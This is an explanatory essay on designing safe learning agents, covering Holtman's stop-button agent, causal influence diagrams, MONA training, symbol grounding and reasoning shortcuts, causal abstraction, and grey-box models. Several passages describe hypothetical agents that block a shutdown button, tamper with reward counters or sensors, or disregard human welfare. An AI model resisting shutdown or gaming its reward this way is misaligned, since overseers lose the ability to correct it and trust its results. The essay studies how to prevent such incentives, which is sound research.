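In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time.

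An experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, the cheese is one of its reasons for choosing a direction. The experimenter can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms use a set of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions, which are goals and how the arrows connect them. A rock that blocks a pipe does not count as an agent under this test, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

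The stop-button agent shows why the test is useful. The robot plans in a world with no path from the decision to block the button, through the button, to the deliveries. A single diagram of the whole robot would include that path, because the stop mechanism really sits between the button and the robot's later actions, so the diagram would allow an incentive to block the button. Holtman notes that a diagram of the learning world will generally not show the indifference he has built in.

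Kenton and colleagues' approach could tell the two cases apart. The experimenter disconnects the button, so that pressing it no longer stops the robot, and gives the robot time to learn this. A factual planner that used to block the button no longer has a reason to, so it changes its policy. The stop-button agent behaves as before if its L is accurate. The experimenter must be able to set and measure every relevant variable, which is easiest in a simulator.

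For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, rather than the policy it produces. If the policy's actions started to have different effects, the finished policy would stay the same, but training again would produce a different one. A graph of such a system should therefore show which results of an action influence the system's training.

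*MONA* (2025) applies the path rule to the training process. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it, so paths run from the action through every later state. The MONA method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which can take the more distant future into account. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the agent then has no control incentive on any later state or reward. The method resembles Holtman's short-horizon planner, but the designers cut the paths in training, and the policy has no hand-written planning world. The theorem describes the incentives of an optimal policy, which training may not produce.

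The link between graph and behaviour is weaker still with language models. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it afterwards. It is useful that people can inspect the diagram, but the language model chooses the action, and nothing forces it to choose the one that scores best in the diagram. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out more generally that even a carefully described incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

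We need experiments to find out whether incentives affect what such agents do. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) places language-model agents in simulated workplaces and compares how often they take a permitted action when it helps with the task and when it is useless. If an agent takes the action more often when it helps, the action's usefulness is probably the reason. This test is similar to moving the mouse's cheese.

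*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the networks' internal values instead. The researchers gave several models simple two-action games, found a direction in each network's values that tracked the incentive, and pushed the values along it. This shifted two Qwen models' choices towards the action the incentive favoured, mainly in games where the incentive alone settles which action is better. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect on the Qwen models. A Llama model gave mixed results, and even a random push affected its choices. The effects were weak overall, so a graph with the correct incentives would still be a poor guide to what these models do.

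## Will the learned part keep the meaning of the programmer's labels?

The path rule applies to a node in a graph, but the programmer cares about a thing in the warehouse. If the node labelled "button" gets its value from something other than the button, every proof about the node still holds but no longer applies to the button. Researchers call the match between a label in the model and what the programmer meant by it *symbol grounding*. Byrnes doubted that this match would last in a machine that keeps learning.

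### A hand-written model of people

Byrnes expects machines to learn their world models from scratch because he thinks the brain does. In his view, people's world model is in the cortex, which starts out random or nearly so, and engineers could plausibly build machines the same way. Holtman answered that evolution has fixed the broad wiring of the visual cortex, even if the individual connections start at random. On that view, the brain also combines a fixed structure with learned detail. But Byrnes was worried about concepts, and fixed wiring doesn't determine what a concept will come to mean.

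He first thought Holtman was proposing an enormous graph with a node for every concept. Suppose a programmer writes five million nodes with labels such as "infinite series" and "dowsing rods". The robot will still need new, unlabeled nodes, perhaps for a chess tactic it has just worked out or a piece of Styrofoam stuck to its leg. It may also build its own node for infinite series, because the programmer's node leaves out much of what the robot has discovered about them. Or it may start using the programmer's node for other things.

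Byrnes was mainly interested in a hand-coded model of human beings, to which a programmer might attach the machine's concern for human welfare. If the machine applied this model to teddy bears, it would trade off people's welfare against the bears'. The machine could also work out how people behave from scratch, as it would with a complicated device it had just invented. It would then not use the hand-coded model or the concern attached to it, and might disregard the welfare of some or all people.

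Better learning could make this second failure more likely. A programmer's model of people will be cruder than one fitted to years of observation, so selecting for accurate predictions favors replacing the programmer's model with a learned one.

### What large nodes avoid

Holtman replied that Byrnes had misunderstood his graphs, in which a single node holds a very large part of the world's state. When the agent forms a new concept, the learned function L changes but the graph does not, so nobody has to locate the concept.

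Byrnes also asked how this differed from building an off switch and not telling the machine about it. Holtman said a curious agent would eventually discover a hidden switch, and safety would then depend on what the agent did next. The stop-button agent's safety doesn't depend on keeping the button secret.

This is a good answer for a stop button or a reward terminal, but not for the model of people. An agent that is supposed to care about people needs a reward function that can identify them in a predicted state, and rerouting arrows outside L doesn't provide one. If that function counts smiling people, as in Holtman's reward-terminal example, something has to determine whether a smiling teddy bear counts. Byrnes said the posts had confused him because he was looking for a solution to this problem, and Holtman confirmed that they were about a different one.

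Even for the button, the hand-drawn graph doesn't specify what is inside its large nodes. Its arrows carry actions into each state node and sensor readings out of it, but L determines what those arrows connect to inside. Holtman told Byrnes that some of them might connect to the wrong things, which he counts as a failure of symbol grounding. In his example, L wrongly predicts that pressing the stop button will blow up the agent's paperclip factory, which would give the agent a reason to guard the button. Holtman thinks such large mistakes are unlikely if the agent starts with a good approximation of its environment.

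Holtman proposes testing whether the sensor readings extracted from the model match those of the real sensors, both now and one step later, in every state and for every action. An agent that passes has grounded the readings, but not necessarily what they stand for. Even with a perfect L, an agent whose reward depends on a paperclip counter could raise its score by tampering with the counter or with its own computer's input, much as the warehouse robot could set off its scanner without a parcel. Holtman suggests capping the reward at, say, 5,000 clips per step. The reward would still depend on the reading, but tampering would gain the agent little more than very efficient production would.

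### A function that ignores the agent's actions

Grounding can also fail for actions. Suppose the warehouse robot has always driven east from cell 12 and arrived in cell 13 each time. One function that fits this record predicts that driving east moves the robot one cell east. Another is a lookup table that returns cell 13 for cell 12, whatever the action. Holtman uses a table of this kind to show that a function can fit every recorded observation without using the action. If the table served as L, waiting, driving north and driving east would all lead to cell 13 in the planning world, so the robot would have no reason to choose driving east, the action that really gets it there.

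He also describes a more elaborate version, in which L contains a model of the agent's own computer, perhaps pieced together from design documents on the internet. L then predicts the robot's movements from the modelled computer's output instead of the action being considered. This also fits the record, because the real computer did send those commands. Holtman told Byrnes that an agent with such an L would freeze up. The half-and-half L in the previous section, which gave the robot a reason to block its button, mixes this function with the correct one.

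Random exploration helps to rule such functions out. Suppose that in cell 12 the robot picks one of its seven actions at random 5% of the time and otherwise drives east. After 100 visits, there is about a 99% chance that it has tried another action there at least once. The cell will then usually have led to different next cells, which a function that ignores the action can't explain. However, each of the other six actions still has a 49% chance of never having been tried there.

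The learner has to fill these gaps by generalising from other cells, and a preference for simpler functions makes this easier. "Driving east moves the robot one cell east" is a single short rule for the whole floor, while the lookup table needs an entry for every state. Holtman expects the two measures together to "usually" ground the actions correctly if the record is large enough.

They can still fail, because the simplest function depends on what the robot has done. If it has nearly always driven round the same loop, "move to the next cell on the loop" may be simpler than a set of rules for seven actions. More exploration would expose the mistake, but engineers can't allow random actions everywhere. Holtman would switch them off whenever something has entered the protected zones around the agent's computer and sensors, so the record has less variety in those situations, and none after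 someone presses the stop button.

### Right decisions from the wrong concepts

Holtman's grounding failures are theoretical. The closest experimental evidence comes from *neuro-symbolic* systems, in which a neural network detects named concepts in an image and hand-written logical rules turn them into a decision. These systems don't plan, but they divide the work between programmer and learner similarly. Developers usually train them with labels for the correct decisions only, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

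*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses *reasoning shortcuts*, where a system fits its training data and obeys its rules but gives the concepts the wrong meaning. One example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". If its network swaps the two concepts, reporting a pedestrian for every red light and a red light for every pedestrian, the car still makes the right decision in every scene.

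The mistake matters if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Real scene | What the swapped detectors report | Car, either way | Ambulance, correct detectors | Ambulance, swapped detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
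| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

More driving data can't reveal the swap, because the first rule treats the two concepts alike. The swap is one of many possible errors. Three combinations of concepts lead to "stop", and the network can report any of the three for each of the three kinds of scene that require stopping. That makes 3³ = 27 ways to get every decision right, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, a decision that follows from M combinations multiplies the count by M<sup>M</sup>. If the rule depends on whether three yes-or-no concepts include an odd number of yeses, each answer follows from four combinations, so there are 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 ways to get every decision right.

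A system can also satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by treating P as false, because the rule is then automatically true (*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, 2026). For example, a robot can obey "if a person is in the aisle, slow down" by never detecting a person. This is most likely when developers have few labelled examples and rely mainly on the rules to guide training.

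Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, that shortcuts do no harm if the system only needs to make the right decision under the original rule. But shortcuts make the system's explanations unreliable, since the car with swapped detectors would stop for a pedestrian and give a red light as the reason. They also undermine formal checks, because an engineer's proof that the car always stops when its pedestrian detector fires would actually show that it stops for red lights.

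### Experiments with digits and dashcam images

Marconato and colleagues tested how often shortcuts occur in three systems that combine rules with networks. DeepProbLog uses the rules to calculate the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the concepts. Semantic Loss penalises a network during training when its output breaks the rules. Logic Tensor Networks also penalise broken rules during training, but they allow a rule to be partly true.

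One task was to work out whether three bits contained an odd number of ones, and another was to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of bits or digits. For each system and task, the researchers kept training networks until they had 30 that gave nearly perfect answers. All of these networks had learned a shortcut in the bit task, as had between 83% and 100% in the addition task. When the researchers made each concept depend only on its own bit or digit, no network learned a shortcut in any of the three systems.

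This restriction wasn't enough when the data were incomplete. In a second addition task, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. A network could then swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right, much as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses true cases or reports false ones, the three systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 for the sums but no higher than 0.3 for the digits.

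The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images. The system had to decide whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right, using 21 yes-or-no concepts such as "road clear" and "obstacle". The researchers used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that decisions obey the rules, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| What the training used | F1 on decisions | F1 on concepts |
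|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Decisions, with pressure to vary the predicted concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Decisions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Decisions, concept labels and the same pressure | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels alone, with the detectors then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the decision score by 3. A developer who compared only decision scores would therefore have chosen the system with worse concepts. Without the labels, the system sometimes reported the same combination of concepts for every scene that called for a particular action.

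Shortcuts don't account for all the errors. Even the systems trained on concept labels scored only about 60, so some concepts must be hard to recognise or badly labelled. These systems still got left turns wrong because annotators had often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. The 21-point improvement therefore measures the effect of leaving out concept labels better than the low score of 39.4 does.

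An agent that keeps learning can also lose the correct meaning of a label. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a DeepProbLog system that learned good concepts on one task and quickly forgot them when trained on a second. It had found a shortcut that gave accurate answers on both the new task and the examples it rehearsed from the old one. So engineers who check a robot's concepts before it starts work can't assume the concepts will stay correct as it keeps learning.

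### When only one meaning fits

The rules sometimes allow no shortcut. Marconato and colleagues give an example in their overview. A network that adds handwritten digits is trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could get both totals right by reading the images correctly, or by reading them as 3 + 6 and 1 + 4. If the training data also include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the network must read the image of a 5 as 5 to get 10. It must then read the 4 as 4 to get 9, the 3 as 3 to get 8, and the 2 as 2 to get 5.

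The number of remaining shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective, and the functions the network can represent. If none remain, a system that fits the decisions perfectly must have the right concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, images that show every concept clearly, and rules that give exactly one answer for each combination of concepts. It also assumes that spreading probability across concepts that lead to different answers can't raise the probability of the system's top answer. DeepProbLog meets this condition, but some systems with partly true rules don't.

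With limited data, the overview describes a guarantee for tasks where the same network reads each of k separate objects, such as the two digits in a sum. The rule must give different answers for "all objects are a" and "all objects are b", whatever a and b are. Addition passes this test, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. A rule that asks only whether two bits differ fails it, since 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1, and a network could therefore exchange the meanings of 0 and 1. If the test is passed and errors in the answers are rare, then

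concept error ≤ constant × (answer error)<sup>1/k</sup>

For two digits, the error in the answers must fall a hundredfold to reduce the limit on the concept error tenfold.

The dashcam task is far from meeting such conditions. Its 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2<sup>21</sup> combinations, or about two million, before the rules exclude any, while its four yes-or-no actions allow at most 16 different answers. Many combinations must therefore lead to the same decision, and a flexible network can't learn from decisions alone which combination is right.

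Developers can look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a logic problem and check whether any other assignment of meanings satisfies all the rules. A quick test is to swap two meanings and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. But the test can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues found a case where no single swap satisfies the rules but a more complicated rearrangement does.

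A complete check is harder. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. When a shortcut is found, their repair procedure adds rules until only the intended meaning fits. This takes at most one round for each alternative meaning, but there can be a great many alternatives.

All these results take the list of concepts as given, so they cover only part of Byrnes's objection. They show how a learner can apply the programmer's concept to the wrong things, but not whether it will replace that concept with one it has invented.

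### Extra information in a named concept

A concept can have the right meaning and also carry information the programmer didn't intend. This *concept leakage* can occur when designers force a network to make its decisions through named concepts. If those concepts leave out something useful, the network can learn to encode the missing information in their numerical values.

Suppose the warehouse robot's network outputs the probability that a person is in the aisle, and a second learned function sets the robot's speed from that number. The robot should also slow down on a wet floor, but the programmer included no concept for that. The network could learn to output these values:

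| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the aisle | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Nobody in the aisle | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Counting values above 0.5 as "person" produces no mistakes, but the second function can also tell from the exact number whether the floor is wet. If a programmer sets the value to 0.01 to see what the robot would do in an empty aisle, the robot also behaves as though the floor were dry, even though the graph shows only the "person" value changing.

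The dashcam experiment by Marconato and colleagues hints at leakage, although it wasn't a test for it. In one version, the researchers trained the detectors on concept labels and then froze them, so training on the decisions couldn't change what the concepts carried. In another, they trained on the labels and the decisions together. The concept scores were almost the same, at 60.3 and 60.5, but joint training raised the decision score from 64.8 to 68.2, so something the concept score didn't measure had improved the decisions.

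Leakage through the concepts' probabilities could produce this pattern, but so could joint training if it moved the detectors' mistakes to scenes where they did less harm. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would stop the network from signalling a wet floor through the difference between 0.99 and 0.90, because both would become 1. The network could then pass on the information only by giving a concept the wrong value, for instance by marking a person as present when the floor is wet but empty, and a check against labelled images could catch that. But the robot would also lose information about how certain the detector was.

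Designers can instead let the system learn unlabelled concepts to hold the extra information. Marconato and colleagues compared their systems with an earlier one, CBM-AUC, which learns such concepts alongside the 21 named ones and uses both to make its decisions. It scored 70.8 on decisions and 62.1 on concepts, so its decisions were better than those of the best DeepProbLog version and its concepts were about as good. But part of each decision then depends on the unlabelled concepts, which is close to the bypass that Byrnes feared.

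### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. In the traffic-light example, three labelled scenes, one for each situation that requires stopping, would in principle be enough if the network treated all scenes of the same kind alike. With 21 concepts, a complete set of labels might have to cover every combination that occurs. Large pretrained models could label images more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that these models get some basic concepts wrong.

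Concept labels alone are also not always enough. In the task with 16 pairs of digits, adding them left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. Encouraging the network to use all the digits evenly raised the score to 88.0, and also requiring it to reconstruct the images raised the score to 96.2. With all three measures, Semantic Loss scored only 47.2, so a combination that works for one system may fail for another.

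Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can replace some of the labels. When Marconato and colleagues trained networks only to add digits, the concept scores were about zero. Networks trained only to multiply scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those trained to do both scored between 98.3 and 99.8. The second task must depend on distinctions that the first one ignores. For example, if the network also had to learn the ambulance's rule, the number of ways to get every decision right would fall from 27 to 4. Three of those 4 would still be shortcuts, but with them the network would misread the light only when a pedestrian is on the road, and neither rule depends on the light in that case.

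An engineer can also get labels by intervening. If they press the stop button and change nothing else, they know the button is down and can check which of the robot's learned values changed. This is easy for buttons, lights and parcels, but nobody can safely stage every situation in which a person might get hurt. The engineer also has to record what they changed. If they only record whether the robot should have stopped, they learn no more than they would from ordinary driving data.

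People can also concentrate their checks on the concepts most likely to be wrong. An ordinary network's uncertainty doesn't help much in finding them, because such networks tend to be confident even about badly grounded concepts. A method called bears trains several networks to solve the same task with different concepts. If some confuse pedestrians with red lights and others don't, their average prediction becomes uncertain for those two concepts and stays certain for green lights. People then label the uncertain ones. According to the overview, this needs fewer labels than relying on a single network's uncertainty, and five to ten networks are enough in practice. Concepts can still be wrong when the networks agree, because all of them may have learned the same shortcut.

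| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on concepts | People's time, in the worst case for every combination | Concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5 on dashcam images |
| Several tasks with shared concepts | Correct answers for each task, and tasks that draw the right distinctions | Concept scores of 98.3 to 99.8 on digits, untested on dashcam images |
| Interventions | Access to the thing itself, and a record of each change | Theoretical argument only, since these experiments didn't try them |
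| Checks on uncertain concepts | Training five to ten networks, plus some labels | Fewer labels needed than when querying one network |

The overview compares ten remedies, but interventions aren't among them. Four of them, including concept labels, had been tried on the dashcam images, and none removed every shortcut.

If a network learns freely and swaps two concepts, someone who notices can fix the error afterwards by exchanging their names. But if the network has merged two concepts, so that it gives the same output for pedestrians and red lights, renaming can't separate them.

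Engineers can avoid much of this trouble for a stop button by feeding its electrical signal straight into the model instead of having a camera network recognise the button. L could still mispredict what a press does, but the model would not need a learned concept to represent the button's current state. No equivalent signal exists for people, so a designer who wanted a machine to care about them would have to rely on labels and checks, and repeat the checks for as long as the machine kept learning.

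## When do hand-written structure and learned detail fit together?

Feeding a stop button's signal directly into the model fixes what the button's label means, but an agent with correct labels can still plan badly. For example, total cholesterol is easy to measure, yet knowing that a diet will raise it doesn't tell a doctor whether the diet is harmful. The coarse variables in a hand-drawn graph have to support correct conclusions about a much more detailed world. If the programmer also supplies equations for a learned function to correct, there must be a way to tell which effects come from the equations and which from the correction.

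### One total with two effects

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses total blood cholesterol to show how a coarse variable can fail. Researchers once thought this total was an important cause of heart disease, and they tested the idea by giving patients diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. The total has two parts, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). According to the consensus the paper cites, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so the result depended on which of them the diet changed.

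Suppose two diets both bring a patient's total to 200. One produces 150 LDL and 50 HDL, and the other produces 100 of each. Suppose also, with numbers invented for the example, that the patient's risk of heart disease in percent is

risk = 10 + 0.1 × (LDL − HDL)

The first diet then gives a risk of 20% and the second a risk of 10%. A graph with a single arrow from the total to heart disease gives only one risk for a total of 200, so it is wrong about at least one of the diets. Data from more patients would only make the estimate of the average risk more precise, and that average depends on how many patients follow each diet. The graph needs separate nodes for LDL and HDL.

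*Causal abstraction* is the relation that holds when a coarse graph passes this test. It needs a function, τ, that turns each detailed state into a coarse one, here by adding LDL and HDL. It also needs a function, ω, that matches each change someone could make in the detailed model with a change in the coarse one. There are then two ways to predict the result of a change *i*. One is to make the change in the detailed model and summarise the result with τ. The other is to translate the change with ω and use only the coarse model. For every allowed change, the two have to agree:

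τ(P<sub>fine</sub> after change i) = P<sub>coarse</sub> after change ω(i)

Rubenstein and colleagues call this an exact transformation. They also require that if someone can add a second change to a first in the detailed model, the same holds for the matching changes in the coarse model.

Adding variables together is sometimes safe. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can replace the detailed variables in a linear model if every detailed cause has the same total effect. If each kilogram on the warehouse robot drains the battery equally, wherever it sits, the programmer can replace the weights of the separate parcels with their sum. If a kilogram over the front wheels drains the battery more than one at the back, the same total weight can have different effects, as with total cholesterol.

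A programmer can also leave some variables out. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the coarse model stays exact if the omitted variables affect nothing else in the model or, in graphs without loops, if nobody intervenes on them. For example, the model can omit whether the floor is wet as long as no action wets or dries it. It then treats the robot's skids as chance and still gives the right probabilities for the variables it keeps. This guarantee no longer applies once the robot gets a mop, because its actions can then change whether the floor is wet.

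### Which changes have to match

Whether a coarse model is exact depends on the list of allowed changes, and a short list makes the test too easy. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give an extreme case. If nobody can intervene on either of two unrelated models, and each has only one set of background conditions with any probability, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other. They therefore proposed a series of stricter definitions:

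- The match has to hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions.
- The function τ determines which changes correspond, so nobody can pair them up conveniently, and every coarse state has to correspond to some detailed state.
- In a *strong abstraction*, every possible change to the coarse variables has a detailed counterpart.
- In a *constructive abstraction*, each detailed variable also contributes to only one coarse variable, or to none.

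Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, but some sensible coarse models don't meet even the definition of strong abstraction. Their example describes an object by its speed, height and mass, and then more coarsely by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone doesn't fix either energy, because the speed and height could still be anything, so τ matches it with no change in the coarse model. Yet doubling the mass of a moving object doubles both energies. The coarse model works only if every allowed change sets speed, height and mass together. A robot that can pick up a parcel while moving would break that condition.

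Holtman's state nodes avoid most of this difficulty, because a node that holds the whole state keeps every detailed variable. The difficulty returns when a designer summarises the state. "The aisle holds five robots" could describe five robots spaced evenly or five queueing at one junction, and a model with an arrow from that number to the delivery time would have to make the same prediction for both.

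### How wrong is a coarse graph?

Few useful coarse models are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a climate model that other researchers learned from maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific. One state of its coarse temperature variable matched what people usually call El Niño, but its predictions were only approximately right.

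To measure such errors, Beckers and colleagues compare the two ways of predicting the result of each change. The error of the coarse model is the largest difference they find:

error = max over changes i and conditions u of distance( τ(fine prediction), coarse prediction )

The error is measured using the most favourable match between the background conditions of the two models. An error of zero means that the abstraction is exact. In the cholesterol example with two diets, the best coarse prediction for a total of 200 is 15%, which is wrong by 5 percentage points for either diet.

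The average error can be much smaller than the maximum. If nine patients in ten follow the first diet, a coarse prediction of 20% has an average error of 1 point, although it is wrong by 10 points for the tenth patient. Beckers and colleagues defend such averages with the example of a thermostat. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider that the heater might superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average comes out right. They may know that the heater has a fan, which makes an even temperature much more likely. Another version of the measure ignores small errors and gives the probability of a large one.

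A planner makes these averages less reliable, because it can choose how to bring about a coarse change. A planner that has to reach a total of 200 as cheaply as possible may choose the diet that few patients follow, and then the nine-in-ten figure no longer applies. The maximum is the safer measure for an agent that searches for unusual ways to reach its goal.

Anyone using these measures also has to say what counts as a large difference. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) objects that this requires deciding how important the coarse variables are before anyone has assessed them, and it proposes a measure based on information theory. Beckers and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the application. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) points out that a low error can also be worthless. In its example,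 a laboratory has a coarse model with an error of about 0.385, but it could get a lower error from a model with only one possible state, which carries no information. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) still uses the largest difference between the two predictions.

Errors in the learned functions add to errors in the graph. Beckers and colleagues prove that replacing an exact coarse model with an approximation that is never wrong by more than α gives a total error of at most α. So a programmer who has the right coarse graph can judge the learned functions by their coarse predictions alone.

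The result is less favourable if the graph is exact for a simulator that is only within α of the real warehouse, because the total error can then be as large as kα, where k measures how much τ magnifies small differences. For example, if a coarse variable records whether a robot has crossed a line, a millimetre of error in the simulated position can change the variable's value.

### Known equations with a learned correction

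A programmer often knows the equation for one mechanism but not everything else that affects the result. A *grey-box model* adds a learned correction to the known equation. Engineers have combined physical equations with neural networks in this way since the 1990s.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to predict how its motor cools after a trip. Let x be the motor's temperature in degrees above the surrounding air, and x′ the rate at which x changes per hour. The programmer knows that a fan removes heat in proportion to x but doesn't know how strongly, so the model is

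x′ = −ax + g(x)

where g is the learned correction. The logs show that x′ = −3x. The model fits them perfectly if a is 3 and g is zero. It fits just as well if a is 0 and g is −3x, or if a is 10 and g is 7x, which would mean that some unknown source keeps heating the motor. For every value of a, the correction g(x) = (a − 3)x gives the same predictions, so a longer log can't show which value is right.

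Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, propose choosing the smallest correction that fits. Their method, APHYNITY, solves this problem:

minimise ‖F<sub>a</sub>‖ subject to dX/dt = F<sub>p</sub>(X) + F<sub>a</sub>(X) for all the training data

Here X is the state, F<sub>p</sub> is a member of the family of known equations, F<sub>a</sub> is the correction, and ‖F<sub>a</sub>‖ is its overall size. For the motor, that size is proportional to |a − 3|, so the method selects a = 3 and a correction of zero.

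The data determine F, the sum of the two parts, so the correction has to be F − F<sub>p</sub>. Making it as small as possible means finding the known equation nearest to F. Yin and colleagues prove that a solution exists if there is always at least one nearest equation (the family of known equations is then called *proximinal*), and that it is unique if there is always exactly one (a *Chebyshev* set).

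With the usual squared distance, a closed and convex family guarantees exactly one solution. Equations of the form −ax, with a anywhere from 1 to 5, meet this condition. Suppose the best fit is a = 3. If a could only be 2 or 4, perhaps because the robot has one of two types of fan, both would be equally far from 3 and the solution would not be unique. If a had to be less than 3, there would be no solution, because there would always be a better value closer to 3.

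Yin and colleagues represent the correction with a neural network and train it together with the unknown physical parameters. They simulate each recorded run from its starting state and gradually increase the penalty for differences between the simulation and the record. Estimating rates of change from neighbouring readings instead produces errors that can grow exponentially over a run.

One test used a simulated pendulum with friction. The training data were 25 runs of 40 time steps, and in the harder version the known equation left out friction.

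| Model | Forecast error (logarithm, lower is better) | Error in physical parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | −2.84 | – |
| Equation without friction | −0.14 | 13.2% |
| Equation without friction, plus any correction that fits | −7.02 | 4.5% |
| Equation without friction, plus smallest correction | −7.86 | 4.0% |
| Full equation | −8.28 | 0.45% |
| Full equation, plus any correction that fits | −7.60 | 4.65% |
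| Full equation, plus smallest correction | −8.31 | 0.39% |

The pendulum equation without friction predicted worse than a network with no physics. It also got the period wrong, because the period was the only number that training could adjust to make up for the missing friction. Adding a network to the equation removed most of both errors, whether or not Yin and colleagues kept the network's correction small.

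Keeping the learned correction small mattered more when the hand-written equation was already complete. An unrestricted network then modeled part of what the equation could already explain, which raised the parameter error about tenfold. The difference was much larger in a simulation of two substances that spread and react, where the parameter error with the complete equations was 25.4% with an unrestricted correction and 0.096% with the smallest one.

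### What known physics saves

Robotics researchers add learned corrections to textbook equations that are nearly right. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a robot that throws objects. A ballistic equation gives the release speed, and a learned correction accounts for friction, air resistance, the distribution of the object's mass and an off-centre grip. *ActivePusher* (2025) uses a similar design for a robot that pushes objects and has little data to learn from. Its network receives the planned push and the physical model's prediction, and outputs a correction to add to the prediction.

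*Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (2026) compared grey-box models with purely learned ones on four benchmarks. The grey-box models were consistently more accurate, particularly with limited data. But they had an advantage, because they were given part of the equations that generated the data. In practice, a programmer's equations may be wrong as well as incomplete.

Hand-written structure can also increase the training data a model needs. *From Grey-Box to Green-Box* (2026) measured how much of the available range of conditions the training data had to cover before a model met an accuracy target. Its models monitored a structure at different temperatures, and the known physics was linear.

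| Target for normalised error | Coverage needed by learned model | Coverage needed by grey-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 30% | 10% |
| Below 10 | 30% | 70% |

The linear physics let the grey-box model extrapolate to cooler temperatures that the data didn't cover, so it reached the loose target with a third of the data the learned model needed. It needed more than twice as much as the learned model to reach the strict target, probably because the straight line was wrong in detail and the correction had to learn to undo it. These figures are for one statistical method on one problem, so a robot designer can't use them to predict how much data hand-written physics will save. But they are a reason to settle the accuracy target before deciding whether to write the physics by hand.

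### The right forecast from the wrong cause

Suppose the fan cools the motor at a rate of 2x and heat also leaks through the casing at a rate of x, but the programmer doesn't know about the leak. The two effects add up to −3x, so the logs are the same as before, and APHYNITY again returns a = 3 with no correction. The resulting equation predicts the logs perfectly, but its fan term includes the cooling from the leak. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the nearest equation in the family but not that the equation identifies the mechanisms that produced the data.

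The mistake matters when the robot plans. The table shows how hot a motor is after one hour if it starts 60 degrees above the surrounding air.

| Action | Model's prediction | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fan running | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Switch the fan off | 60.0 | 22.1 |
| Make the fan cool twice as strongly | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrap the casing so that no heat leaks | 3.0 | 8.1 |

A robot trying to save its battery would keep the fan on longer than necessary, because the model predicts that the motor won't cool without it. If someone stacks parcels against the casing, the robot will set out with its motor hotter than the model predicts. The error appears only when an action changes one mechanism but not the other. If the fan was always running in the logs, testing the model on held-out logs can't reveal the error.

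The pendulum did better because gravity can account for little of the missing friction. Friction depends on the pendulum's speed, while the pull of gravity depends on its angle, and speed and angle are nearly uncorrelated over a swing when friction is light. The leak is proportional to x, exactly like the fan's effect, so the fan can account for all of it. *OrthoReg* (2026) describes the smallest correction as the result of a least-squares projection onto the known equations. This projection attributes to those equations everything they can express, even when it has another cause.

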